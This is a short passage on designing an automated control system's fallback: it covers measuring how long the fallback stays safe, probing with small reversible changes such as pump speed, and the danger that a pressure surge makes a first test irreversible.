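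A designer can investigate some of this before deployment by measuring how long the fallback remains safe under as many kinds of fault as possible. If the fallback is safe for only six hours, the system can use that time to try steps small enough to undo. A tiny change in pump speed might show which way the controls respond and let the system replace one irreversible choice with a series of reversible ones. But someone still has to know that the step is small enough. If a slight pressure surge can tip the controls from Shifted into Reversed, the first test command may be irreversible.
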